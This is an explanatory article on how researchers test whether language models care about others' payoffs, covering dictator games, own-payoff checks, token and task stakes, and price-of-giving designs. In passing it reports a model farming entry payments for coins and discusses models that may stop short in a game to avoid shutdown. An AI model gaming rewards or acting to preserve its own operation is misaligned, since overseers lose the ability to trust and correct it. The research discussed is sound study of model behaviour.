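# How to tell whether a language model cares about others' payoffs

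## The claim that a model cares about others' payoffs, and its rivals

In the dictator game, an experiment from economics, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. Nobody can punish a stingy dictator, so a player who wants only money should keep everything. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), the game gave researchers their first evidence that some people do not act that way. Across many experiments, human dictators give away about 28 per cent on average. In the last few years researchers have run the game with large language models, which mostly give more than that.

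Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small, now dated model that Meta released in 2024 and that anyone can download. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, told it that it was a decision maker paired with another player. They asked it to divide $100 and to reply only with the whole number of dollars the other player would get. On average, it gave away $46.40. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the game on eight models from eight developers, and most of them centred on an even split. When the models departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half.

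Such a model may have an other-regarding preference, a stable disposition to choose partly according to what others receive. At least four other explanations fit the number just as well: a mistake or number habit, a memorised result, a learned norm, and a role. Einwiller and colleagues list similar explanations (biases from training, the absence of any self-interest, fairness as a safe answer) and concede that they are hard to isolate.

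### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and does the same again.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting how existing documents continue. Meta pre-trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, many of them from the web, using data up to the end of 2023, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Economists had been writing about the dictator game for decades by then, so the training data very probably included descriptions of it. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

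Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Meta's staff tuned the model on example replies to instructions, then on human feedback using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better-rated of two replies more probable. The "preference" in that name refers to the preferences of the people who rated the replies and has no bearing on whether the model has its own. Neither stage gives the model money or anything to spend it on, and the $100 exists only as words in the prompt.

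To get the figure of 46.4, Zhang and colleagues took the model's ten likeliest next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and computed the weighted average. The average can be 46.4 even if the model never answers "46". A hypothetical model that gives 50 with a probability of 92.8 per cent and 0 with a probability of 7.2 per cent would average 46.4, and so would one that gives 50 with a probability of 64 per cent and 40 with a probability of 36 per cent. The first usually splits evenly but occasionally keeps everything, while the second always gives either half or slightly less.

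### Preference, utility and norm

In economics, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that shows up in choices. A person prefers A to B if they take A when both are on offer, whatever they feel about either. A utility function is a formula that scores each outcome so that the chosen option always has the highest score. For a player who wants only money, the score is the money kept, and the best move in the dictator game is to give nothing. If the score also depends on what the recipient gets, some giving can be best. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) uses the term "distributional preferences" for how a chooser values different allocations between itself and others.

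A norm is a rule about what one should do in a kind of situation, such as "split equally". Norms can enter a utility function too. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simple version for games of cooperation. Adapted to the dictator game, it reads:

u = x − γ(n − c)² when c is below n, and u = x otherwise.

Here x is the money the player keeps, c the amount given, n the amount the norm requires, and γ the strength of the player's wish to comply. The penalty is small for falling slightly short of the norm and large for falling far short. The formula leaves out the recipient's payoff, so this player gives in order to follow a rule, and would give the same amount if the money never reached the recipient, as long as the rule still seemed to apply.

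### Five ways to reach 46

A mistake or number habit is an answer that depends on features of the text unrelated to who gets what. The prompt contains the word "divide" and the number 100, which are enough to make "50" a natural continuation. A little probability on smaller numbers then pulls the average down to 46. The model could also assign the number to the wrong player. Near an even split, that error is very hard to notice, because a model that was set to keep $46 and give $54 would print the same reply.

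There is some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, that models choose 50 out of a general habit about numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probabilities that 18 families of models assign to each number when the prompt asks for a random integer. Instruction tuning concentrated the answers on a few favourites. For example, the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a range of 1 to 30 was 14. For a range of 1 to 100, the tuned models typically gave multiples of 10 almost no probability, so a general habit about numbers would make them avoid 50. Models might still have a habit of halving whatever sum the prompt mentions, which we can't tell from requests for random numbers.

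The model may instead be reproducing a memorised result, meaning an answer from training texts that describe the same or a similar experiment. A likely source is the ultimatum game, which resembles the dictator game except that the second player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Many human proposers in that game offer exactly half, and a model that confused the two games would answer 50 most of the time. The published human average for the dictator game itself is 28, which does not fit well as the source. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared the dictator giving of twelve open models with that average, and none matched it to within a preset margin of 5 points.

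Bin Tareaf also shows how to test whether a model is repeating published behaviour from memory, by changing the payoffs so that this behaviour no longer earns the most points. In his version of the ultimatum game, the responder received 40 points out of 100 for refusing, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. He then made a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. One of the twelve models, the only one with reasoning training, switched from refusing to accepting where accepting began to earn more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which puts its boundary at roughly a third of the total, the threshold usually reported for people. Llama-3.1-8B refused too rarely and too erratically for him to locate any boundary.

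A more direct explanation would be that the model learned the rule "split equally" in training and applies it whenever a prompt looks like a division between two parties. Following this rule with some slack would easily produce Llama's 46.4. People do hold this norm. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting £10, paying them extra for matching the most common rating. Participants rated the even split most appropriate, whether a person or a language model acting for a person divided the money. They rated most splits, especially stingy ones, as less appropriate when the language model made them. If the people who rate replies during post-training share these views, their ratings would push a model towards an even split, though nobody has shown that this explains Llama's result.

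A role is the character that a model plays in a reply, such as the assistant or a typical participant in an experiment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting text about people requires modelling them, and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. On this account, the 46 is what the network predicts a helpful, polite character would give. The same network can produce other characters on request. When Zhang and colleagues put the word "generous" before "decision maker" in the prompt, the average gift was 49.1, and with "selfish" it was 22.1. This is only weak evidence against the model having a preference, since a person who agrees to play a miser will also act like one. But it does show that the reply depends on the assigned role, and that the neutral prompt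 also assigns one, if only by default. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

The last explanation is that the model has an other-regarding preference. In that case its reply depends on both payoffs, and 46.4 is the point where another dollar for the other player is worth no more than the dollar it costs. If the other player's payoff changes, the reply should change too.

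The five explanations can also be true together. A model might have learned a norm from its training texts, apply it because the Assistant character is fair-minded, and still print a low number now and then out of confusion. The practical question is which of them explains most of the model's choices, and whether anything is left for the preference to explain.

### What "genuine" could mean

People who ask whether a model's generosity is genuine may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

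The weakest claim is that the model has a stable disposition to make choices that depend on what others receive, even when the wording, the price of giving or the setting changes. This is a claim about behaviour, and it is all that "other-regarding preference" means as defined above.

In a stronger sense, the claim requires that some quantity inside the network rises and falls with the recipient's payoff, and that altering this quantity changes the gift. A disposition does not guarantee this, because a large enough collection of separate rules, one for each kind of prompt, could imitate a concern for payoffs without the network ever computing the recipient's payoff. A network could also represent the recipient's payoff accurately without using it.

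In its strongest sense, the claim is that the model feels concern for how the other party fares. Leng and Yuan treat words such as "self-interest" and "reciprocity" as labels for statistical regularities learned in training, and they deny that the labels imply intentions or consciousness.

Tests of a model's choices give evidence about how it is disposed to treat others' payoffs. Studies that measure its internal activity and intervene on it give evidence about what inside the model causes those choices. Neither settles whether the model feels anything.

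### Why a single split cannot decide

Economists also have trouble telling whether people care about others' payoffs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) points out that giving in the dictator game can reflect altruism, a fairness norm or concern for one's self-image. A single amount given does not show which of these explains it.

If the norm for the norm-follower above is $50, giving one more dollar costs the player a dollar and reduces the penalty by about 2γ(50 − c). The two are equal when the shortfall, 50 − c, is 1/(2γ). With γ = 0.139, the shortfall is $3.60, so the player gives $46.40.

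A player with no norm could instead maximize the score √k + w√r, where k is the money the player keeps, r is the money the recipient gets, and w is the weight on the recipient. The square roots make each further dollar add less to the score than the one before. The score is highest when r/k = w², so with w = 0.93 the player again gives 46.4.

So the observation fits both players perfectly, and asking the same question a thousand times would only measure the same point more precisely. Changing the terms distinguishes them. Suppose every dollar given becomes four dollars for the recipient. The norm-follower still gives 46.4, because its rule concerns the dollars handed over. The other player gives 77.6, because each dollar given now does more for the recipient.

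Each explanation has to account for the model's choices across several changes to the game. The table gives each one's predictions for six of them. The own-payoff test is a task with no other party, which shows whether the model seeks more for itself. The price of giving is how much the giver loses for each unit the recipient gains. The consistency test checks whether many choices fit a single utility function. Rewording changes the game's description but not its options or payoffs. New settings are games the researcher did not use when working out the model's rule. Changed recipients include an absent one and one who gains nothing.

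| Test | Mistake or number habit | Memorised result | Learned norm | Role | Other-regarding preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Often misses the larger sum | Correct only if the task is familiar | Takes the larger sum | Depends on the character | Takes the larger sum |
| Price of giving | No orderly response | Stays at the published split | Stays at half, or moves to equal final payoffs | Moves as the character would | Usually moves in an orderly way |
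| Consistency | Fails if answers scatter, passes if they stick to one share | Passes if one share repeats | Passes | Passes while the character holds | Passes |
| Rewording | Shifts with digits, labels and order | Breaks down once the game is unrecognisable | Holds while the situation still calls up the rule | Shifts with words that change the character | Holds |
| New settings | Does not carry over | Fails where no published result exists | Carries over where the rule applies | Carries over with the character | One fitted rule predicts the new choices |
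| Changed recipients | No change | No change, unless texts cover the variant | No change while the rule seems to apply | Depends on the character | Giving stops when the recipient gains nothing |

Some rows separate the explanations much better than others. Consistency is a weak test, because a model that mechanically gives away half of every budget passes it, since those choices maximize some utility function. Varying the price of giving is a stronger test, but it can still fail to separate a rule from a preference. If each dollar given from a $100 budget becomes four, a rule of equal final payoffs and a sincere dislike of inequality both lead to giving $20, which leaves each player with $80. Changing the recipient does more to separate a norm from a preference, since only the preference requires that someone actually benefit. The role column is the hardest to distinguish from a preference.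 If a character holds steady through every change of wording and setting, and its choices always follow the recipient's payoff, the two explanations make the same predictions in every row. They then differ only on whether the preference belongs to the character or to the network that produces it.

The own-payoff row affects how to read all the others. Dictator games measure generosity by what the giver sacrifices, and a model that is indifferent to money sacrifices nothing by giving away $46, or all $100. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may lack self-interest, which would be a problem for the test itself. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not choose more for itself when nobody else is involved, the $46 it gives away is very weak evidence of how much weight it gives to anyone else's payoff.

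## Checking that the model values its own payoff

Experimenters can assume that a person values $100, since nearly everyone has a use for it. With a language model, they have to check this first. If the model loses nothing by giving, changing the price of a gift or looking for a consistent pattern across many gifts reveals little.

Suppose that a model scores each outcome as

score = a × own payoff + b × other's payoff,

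where a and b are the weights it puts on the two payoffs, and that it picks the outcome with the highest score. Doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the ranking as it was, so the model's choices can reveal only the ratio b/a. With $100 to divide, a gift of g dollars scores 100a + (b − a)g. The model therefore gives everything if b is larger than a, and nothing if b is smaller. Gifts in between require diminishing returns, as in the score √k + w√r that reproduced Llama's $46.40 with w = 0.93. Written with both weights, that score is a√k + b√r, and w is b/a. A model with a = 1 and b = 0.93 gives $46.40. So does a model with a = 0.001 and b = 0.00093, which has almost nothing at stake in the game.

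If a is zero, the model loses nothing it values by giving money away, so a model that still put some weight on the recipient would hand over all $100. If b is also zero, all splits score the same and something else must determine the gift, perhaps a habit of halving or the norm of splitting equally. A dislike of unequal outcomes could also lead such a model to give half. That would be an other-regarding preference, but the gift would not show how much the model would give up to satisfy it.

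The own-payoff test has no recipient, so the score is just a × own payoff. A model with a above zero takes the largest sum on offer, and a model with a at zero has no reason to. Many models may do badly on this test, since only one of the twelve in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game followed the payoffs. That game had a second player, though, so ideas about fairness may have affected the models' choices.

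### Paying a model in tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, worked out a way to pay a language model. OpenAI charged customers $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so the researchers promised the model that they would buy more or fewer tokens depending on its answer. Johnson paid with his own money so that he too had something to lose. They did not alter the model.

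Soon afterwards the same two researchers used this payment to study giving, beginning with an own-payoff test. Several OpenAI models chose their own payoff from a range, with no other party involved. Some prompts asked about accepting tokens and others about refusing them, so the highest-paying answer was not always the same. This keeps a model from passing just by repeating the biggest number in the prompt or agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes, since either habit earns the maximum under the "accept" wording but nothing under the "refuse" wording.

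The strongest model in the study, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 per cent of trials, while the weaker models rarely did. In the dictator games that followed, its median gift was about 30 per cent of the sum, close to the human average of 28 per cent. It gave substantially less to the human experimenter or an anonymous charity than to another AI system.

Text-davinci-003 reliably took the most tokens when alone, so the 30 per cent it gave away can be read as a sacrifice, in the limited sense that it would otherwise have taken those tokens. The weaker models' gifts can't be read that way. The share text-davinci-003 gave also varied by recipient, which is evidence against a habit of always naming the same one, though changing the recipient also changes the prompt's wording, which could affect the answer.

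These models date from 2022, and OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how current systems behave. The researchers have also become more careful in describing their findings. Their first write-up described behaviour consistent with self-interest and altruism. The later version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, concludes that the models simulate altruism, according to the news story reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’ altruism displayed by large language models*. That wording fits a model playing a role at least as well as a model with a preference.

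### Two models that both give 50

Two invented models, A and B, each give away 50 of 100 points every time. A researcher then offers each model a choice between 40 and 60 points for itself, 200 times, shuffling the order of the options and using the "refuse" wording in half of the prompts. Model A ends up with the 60 points in 190 trials and model B in 104.

A common way to turn such counts into a weight, a, is to assume that the log-odds of taking the larger sum equal a times the difference between the sums. For A, odds of 190 to 10 give log-odds of 2.94, and dividing by the 20-point difference gives a = 0.147 per point. For B, odds of 104 to 96 give log-odds of 0.08 and a = 0.004. A model that answered at random would take the larger sum between 93 and 107 times in about two out of three such tests, so B's weight is indistinguishable from zero.

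When A gives away 50 points, it gives up something that it takes 95 per cent of the time when nobody else is involved. B hasn't been shown to seek points, so the same gift is evidence of a sacrifice by A but not by B.

B may still care about the recipient. To test this, the researcher could offer B two options that both leave it with 50 points, one giving the other player 40 and the other giving 60. If B reliably chose the second, it would have some concern for the other player that the dictator game can't measure. A's result doesn't show that A cares about the recipient, because a model that wants points for itself and also obeys a rule to split equally would produce the same numbers.

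### What can serve as a stake

The example assumed that points matter to A. Researchers have tried several kinds of payoff, and each requires its own assumption.

| Stake | What the model faces | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated points or dollars | A number in the prompt | The model treats a larger number as better for itself |
| Purchased tokens or hardware | A promise to use the model more, or to give it more computing power | The model acts as if the promise were true, and favours outcomes in which it has more of these |
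| A task to perform | The work it has just chosen | Some kinds or amounts of work are worse for the model than others |
| Costs inside a text environment | Prices in coins for going somewhere or reading something | The coins are scarce and the model keeps track of them |
| Threatened shutdown | A statement that a certain choice will end its operation | The model favours continuing, and is not acting out stories about machines that do |

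Stated points are the easiest stake to use, and almost every dictator game with language models has used them. Models do at least make orderly choices about them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a certain number of abstract tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. They varied the certain amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the certain amount. A model that put no value on tokens would have no such switching point. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5, which is what a player who wants as many tokens as possible would do.

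But GPT-5.6 Sol also switched at 9.5 when the tokens were for a human user, and again when they were for another AI system. Three more models, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, showed no meaningful difference between recipients either. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly treat such questions as arithmetic and pick the option with the larger expected value. A model that does this will pass the own-payoff test whether or not it has any interest in the outcome. And if a model values a token equally wherever it goes, then a equals b, the term (b − a)g is zero, and every split of a fixed total is worth the same to it. It would then lose nothing it values by giving tokens away in a dictator game, even though it passed the test.

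The remedy is to repeat the solo task with the payoff going to someone else. Five of the nine models treated the recipients differently. Kimi K3 accepted a guaranteed amount 1.82 tokens lower when the tokens were for a person than when they were for itself, and Claude Opus 5 accepted one 1.10 tokens lower. Models like these evidently take account of who is paid, so a researcher can at least ask how much more or less they value their own tokens.

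### Hypothetical and real stakes

Economists pay participants real money because what people say they would do with a hypothetical $50 often differs from what they do with a real $50. Johnson and Obradovich used the trust game to test whether text-davinci-003 also behaves differently when the stakes are real. If the model wrote "B", the experimenter would buy a fixed number of tokens. If it wrote "A", he could choose to buy any number from zero to three times that many, so writing "A" meant trusting him.

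The model trusted the other player in 103 of 110 games when it was promised actual tokens, and in 26 of 110 when the prompt called the payoffs hypothetical. In a second experiment, the researchers made the wording uniform across conditions and automated the queries, and the counts were 77 and 45. The gap fell from 70 percentage points to 29, which suggests that incidental wording caused much of the first result.

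In a version with no human decision, the model again chose between a fixed number of tokens and an uncertain number between zero and three times as many. When promised actual tokens, it took the fixed number in all 110 trials of both experiments. This makes its trust in the experimenter harder to interpret as a pursuit of tokens. It may have expected a person to be generous, or it may have answered "A" because that was the polite reply to someone who had asked, in effect, whether it trusted him.

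The model's choices did not change with the size of the stake, over endowments from $5.30 to $16.20. This doesn't show that the model ignores its own payoff, because both options grew in proportion, and a player who valued every token equally would not have changed its answer either.

It is hard to call any of this a real stake, because the model saw only words. Johnson had not bought the tokens when the model answered, and he was still buying them when the paper came out because OpenAI limited how fast he could. The model would have given the same replies if he had intended to break his promise. Real money differs from hypothetical money for a human participant because of what happens after the experiment, but for a model that answers once and carries nothing forward, the only difference is a sentence in the prompt.

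A short explanation of what the tokens would bring about can matter a good deal. Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that, for an AI recipient, more tokens meant more GPU cores (the processors that models run on) or stronger steering of its future replies towards helpful behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one such condition, usually by becoming more cautious, as people tend to do when stakes become real. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change its choices for GPU cores or steering but became more cautious when a person's money was involved. Mikaelson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models took the stakes as real.

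No stake works for every model in the own-payoff test. A promise of GPU cores would give Opus 5 a reason to be careful, but apparently not Gemini.

Removing the payment altogether may change little, at least on one measure. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting the payment scheme from the prompts lowered an index of how consistently a GPT model chose between risky options by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 made a Qwen model markedly less consistent. But a model can be perfectly consistent about sums it has no interest in, so the small drop doesn't establish that stating a payoff works as well as promising to pay it.

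### Stakes that arrive during the conversation

A stake is more convincing if the model encounters it before the conversation ends. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a text environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters that the model could read and answer. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using open-ended prompts. The letters in one room were about those topics. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and letters disparaging the model.

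When allowed to explore freely, Claude Opus 4 devoted 42 per cent of its reading to its favourite topics and Claude Sonnet 4 devoted 55 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 devoted 26 per cent, about what random reading would produce, so its favourite topics did not work as a payoff for that model.

Tagliabue and Dung then gave each model 200 coins and charged for entry to the rooms: 20 coins for the favourite, 10 each for coding and repetitive tasks, and 2 for the disparaging letters. The favourite's share fell to 36 per cent for Opus 4 and 28 per cent for Sonnet 4, and barely changed for Sonnet 3.7. They note that a tenfold price difference would ordinarily push demand close to zero, and they take the remaining visits as a sign of a strong preference.

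The prices constrained Opus 4 less than that comparison implies. It paid to enter a room, not for each letter in it. Even if it had paid again for every letter, its average session (6.0 favourite letters, 3.5 on coding, 3.1 repetitive and 4.0 disparaging) would have cost 194 coins, still within the budget. The coins had no other use, as Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge, so a model that spent them all lost nothing. Opus 4 also tracked its coins poorly and sometimes behaved as if it had run out when it had plenty left.

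Turning the coins into a reward had a much larger effect. The favourite room paid 2 coins on entry and the disparaging one paid 20. Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room (3.6 letters against 3.3), but Sonnet 4 read more in the disparaging room (4.6 against 2.5), as did Sonnet 3.7 (5.8 against 2.3). Sonnet 3.7 also kept walking in and out to collect the entry payment, and earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. The same useless coins had hardly affected Sonnet 3.7 as a cost, so a researcher who tested only costs or only rewards would badly misjudge how much its own coins affect its choices.

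Using work instead of coins as the payoff avoids the question of what a model would want coins for. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten developers and made each model carry out the task it chose. In one experiment, the model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

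At the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The creative tasks are a control, because models that simply liked short answers would have cut both kinds of task equally. The gap was larger in more capable models, although the trend was too weak to be sure of among the nine models that don't reason before answering.

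In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer from a set of 180 real Quora questions and 20 written to elicit what models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model ranked the open-ended questions highest, usually the abstract and reflective ones, and all 20 models ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments low. The gap between the top and bottom categories typically implied that a model would choose the top one 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, and they began the tasks they chose with no way of knowing that the researchers would stop them after 300 tokens.

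The consequences of these choices follow within the same reply, so the model doesn't have to believe a promise. But several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, which Wang and colleagues corrected for when ranking the tasks. The researchers had no access to the models before post-training, so they couldn't tell at which stage the preferences arose. A model might also choose less drudgery because the people in its training texts do, in which case the choice would reflect a role it is playing.

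Stronger models also less often had circular preferences among the Quora questions, where they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score on the capability index, 12, compared with 57 for the best model. An own-payoff test is therefore most likely to fail on small models like Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues' experiment had no second player, but a researcher could easily add one. Suppose a model chooses to sort 20 words instead of 40 in 90 per cent of solo trials, and the researcher then asks it to divide 60 words between itself and another model. Taking 40 would mean accepting a workload it usually avoided when working alone, and the test would not involve money.

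A giver's own assignment can be a stake in the same way. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, watched five models work alongside other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for the others when helping them meant giving up less of something else. A model that put no value on what it gave up would have had no reason to respond to how much it was giving up.

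Responses to threatened shutdown are among the hardest to interpret, even though shutdown looks like the highest stake. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier game in which the model collects points but receives a penalty, such as shutdown, if it reaches the maximum. A model that stops short may prefer to keep operating. It may also be following the many stories in which a machine fears being switched off, or taking the rule as a hint about how the experimenter wants it to play.

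### The objection that a model has nothing to spend money on

Many readers will think that no stake can matter to a model, since it can't buy lunch with $54 or do anything with unspent tokens. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues write that models "don't actually want anything" because they are not sentient. If they are right, a model that gives money away gives up nothing it values.

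The usual reply is that a stake only has to affect choices, because a preference in the economist's sense requires nothing more. People playing Monopoly compete hard for banknotes that are worthless outside the game, and a player who lets a friend off the rent makes a sacrifice within it. Cook and colleagues themselves accept that training leaves models with tendencies similar to preferences. The own-payoff test doesn't need to settle whether those tendencies should be called preferences.

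The Monopoly example also shows the limit of the reply. Someone who is generous with toy money may be stingy with wages, so a stake that changes a model's choices in one game supports conclusions only about that game and similar ones. There is some evidence that models' choices in one setting don't predict much about their behavior in others. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that used models' own preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect.

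The solo task has to use the same stake as the dictator game, since a model that seeks GPU cores may be indifferent to dollars. It also has to use the same prompt and assigned role. The prompt must not tell the model to earn as much as possible, because the test would then measure obedience. Mikaelson and colleagues found that adding the words "your goal is to maximize" to some of their scenarios shifted the choices.

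## Changing the price of giving

Once a model has shown that it takes more for itself when it can, a researcher can vary the price of giving, which is the amount the giver loses for each dollar or point the recipient gains. In the standard dictator game, every dollar given becomes one dollar for the recipient, so the price is always 1. In the modified dictator game, each token has a value for the giver and a value for the recipient, and the price is the first divided by the second. If a token is worth 1 point to the giver when kept and 2 points to the recipient when passed on, the price is 0.5.

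### How people respond

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this game with 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided 40 to 100 tokens in each of eight problems, and the 34 students in the last session had three more problems. The price of giving ranged from 0.25 to 4. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision per student, with another student as the recipient.

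At a price of 1, the students gave away 23 per cent on average, about as much as in other dictator games. They gave more when giving was cheaper, passing on average 12.7 of 60 tokens at a price of 2, 14.6 at a price of 1 and 19.4 at a price of one half.

Those averages combine students who wanted different things. Forty students (22.7 per cent) kept everything in every problem. Another 25 (14.2 per cent) always left both players with equal payoffs, and 11 (6.2 per cent) maximised the total payoff by always giving the tokens to whichever player got more points for them. Andreoni and Miller then assigned each remaining student to the closest of these patterns. That put 47.2 per cent of all students in the selfish group, 30.4 per cent in the equalising group and 22.4 per cent in the total-maximising group. All but three students, about 98 per cent, chose consistently enough to fit some utility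 function, which is what the GARP in the title tests.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected far more choices per person. Their 76 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 decisions by moving a pointer on a graph, with budgets that a computer drew at random. Twenty of them (26.3 per cent) were perfectly selfish. Only two fitted the total-maximising pattern exactly and two the equalising one, and most of the others fell somewhere in between, more often leaning towards a larger total than towards a smaller gap. (Their summary of Andreoni and Miller's results swaps the equalising and total-maximising shares.)

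A player who cares about another player's payoff may want it to be low. Andreoni and Miller also gave the 34 students in their last session fixed divisions of tokens and let them set the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. When a student held 20 tokens and the other player held 110, eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents, giving up some of their own money so that the other player would lose more.

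### One budget at three prices

The patterns are easiest to compare with a single budget. The giver has 100 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and m points to the recipient if given, where m is 0.25, 1 or 4. The price of giving is 1/m, so it falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25 as m rises.

If the giver passes g tokens, it ends up with 100 − g points and the recipient with mg. An equaliser passes 100/(1 + m) tokens, which gives both the same payoff. A maximiser of the total, 100 + (m − 1)g, passes everything if m is above 1 and nothing if m is below 1. At m = 1 the total is always 100, so every gift is equally good for the maximiser.

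| Chooser | Tokens passed at m = 0.25 | At m = 1 | At m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the tokens | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equaliser of payoffs | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Maximiser of the total | 0 | anything | 100 |
| Maximiser of √k + 0.93√r | 18 | 46 | 78 |

The last row is the player with diminishing returns whose gift matched Llama's $46.40 in the standard game (k is the giver's payoff and r the recipient's). The middle column is the standard game. Of the four choosers who give anything there, three pass about half, and the maximiser of the total could do the same because every split gives the same total. The other two columns distinguish the four.

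The equaliser passes fewer tokens as the price of giving falls. It passes 80 when each is worth a quarter of a point to the recipient, but only 20 when each is worth four. The recipient still does better at the lower price, because both players end up with 80 points instead of 20. The maximiser of the total passes nothing at m = 0.25, as a selfish player would, and everything at m = 4. Both types choose according to what the recipient gets. A researcher who scored models by whether they pass more tokens at lower prices would therefore give the equaliser a poor score, although it gives up more than any other type in the table when the price is high.

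Researchers' intuitions are a poor guide here, if they resemble other people's. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic choices, some of them about sharing, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in the same problems. People's predictions were highly correlated with their own choices. Someone who would give more at a low price may therefore see the same response in a model as the obvious sign of altruism. Researchers can guard against this with little effort by writing down what each kind of chooser would do before they run anything.

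Average gifts can also mislead. A group made up of the three patterns in Andreoni and Miller's proportions, each played exactly, would pass an average of 24 tokens at m = 0.25 and 28 at m = 4. That small difference would hide strong responses in opposite directions. A language model's replies also vary from run to run, so its average gift can hide the same kind of mixture, and the spread of gifts at each price matters more than the mean. Andreoni and Miller avoided the problem by having each student choose at five or more prices. A researcher can do this with a model by asking about several prices in one conversation, but the model's earlier answers are then in its context, and it may just continue their pattern.

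### What a response to price can establish

Changing the price of giving can measure how much weight a model puts on the recipient's payoff. Suppose the model maximizes the simple score from the own-payoff test, a × own payoff + b × other's payoff. If each token given is multiplied by m, a gift of g tokens scores 100a + (bm − a)g, so the model gives everything when m is above a/b and nothing when m is below it. The standard game, where m = 1, shows only which of the two weights is larger. If the researcher raises m in small steps and the model starts to give when m is somewhere between 1.5 and 2, it values a point for the recipient at between half and two-thirds of a point for itself.

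Real choices are seldom so sharp, and the pattern across prices has to be compared with the rows of the table. A model would give 50 at every price if it had memorised the even split or habitually halved whatever it was asked to divide. But so would a player who wanted to maximise the product of the two payoffs, because (100 − g) × mg peaks at g = 50 whatever m is. A flat response therefore doesn't refute a preference, but it isn't evidence of one either.

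Gifts that follow one aim across many prices are better evidence than a gift at a single price. A habit of picking certain numbers would not produce gifts of 80, 50 and 20, and neither would memory of the standard game. A multiplier such as 2.6 is safer than one of Andreoni and Miller's, because their budgets, with tokens worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, have been in print since 2002 and a model may remember them. Gifts of 80, 50 and 20 could still come from a norm that both players should end up with the same amount. Gifts that maximise the total could also have another explanation, as Mikaelson and colleagues suspected that newer models treat choices about tokens as arithmetic and pick the largest number. Such a model would pass all 100 tokens at m = 4 because 400 is more than 100.

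Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, used a multiplier to re-examine an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 gave away half its money. The original experimenters had attributed this to fairness, but Dodivers and Rafai concluded that half was a focal point, an answer that stands out as obvious. GPT-4o's gifts, however, fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. Both would count as other-regarding preferences, and the multiplier distinguishes between them.

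In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between itself and another person at 25 pairs of exchange rates. They ran the whole series 100 times. They measured responses to price with a rank correlation between the relative price of the two payoffs and the relative amounts bought, which runs from −1 (always buying relatively less of whatever costs more) to +1. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged −0.951 and the human participants −0.681.

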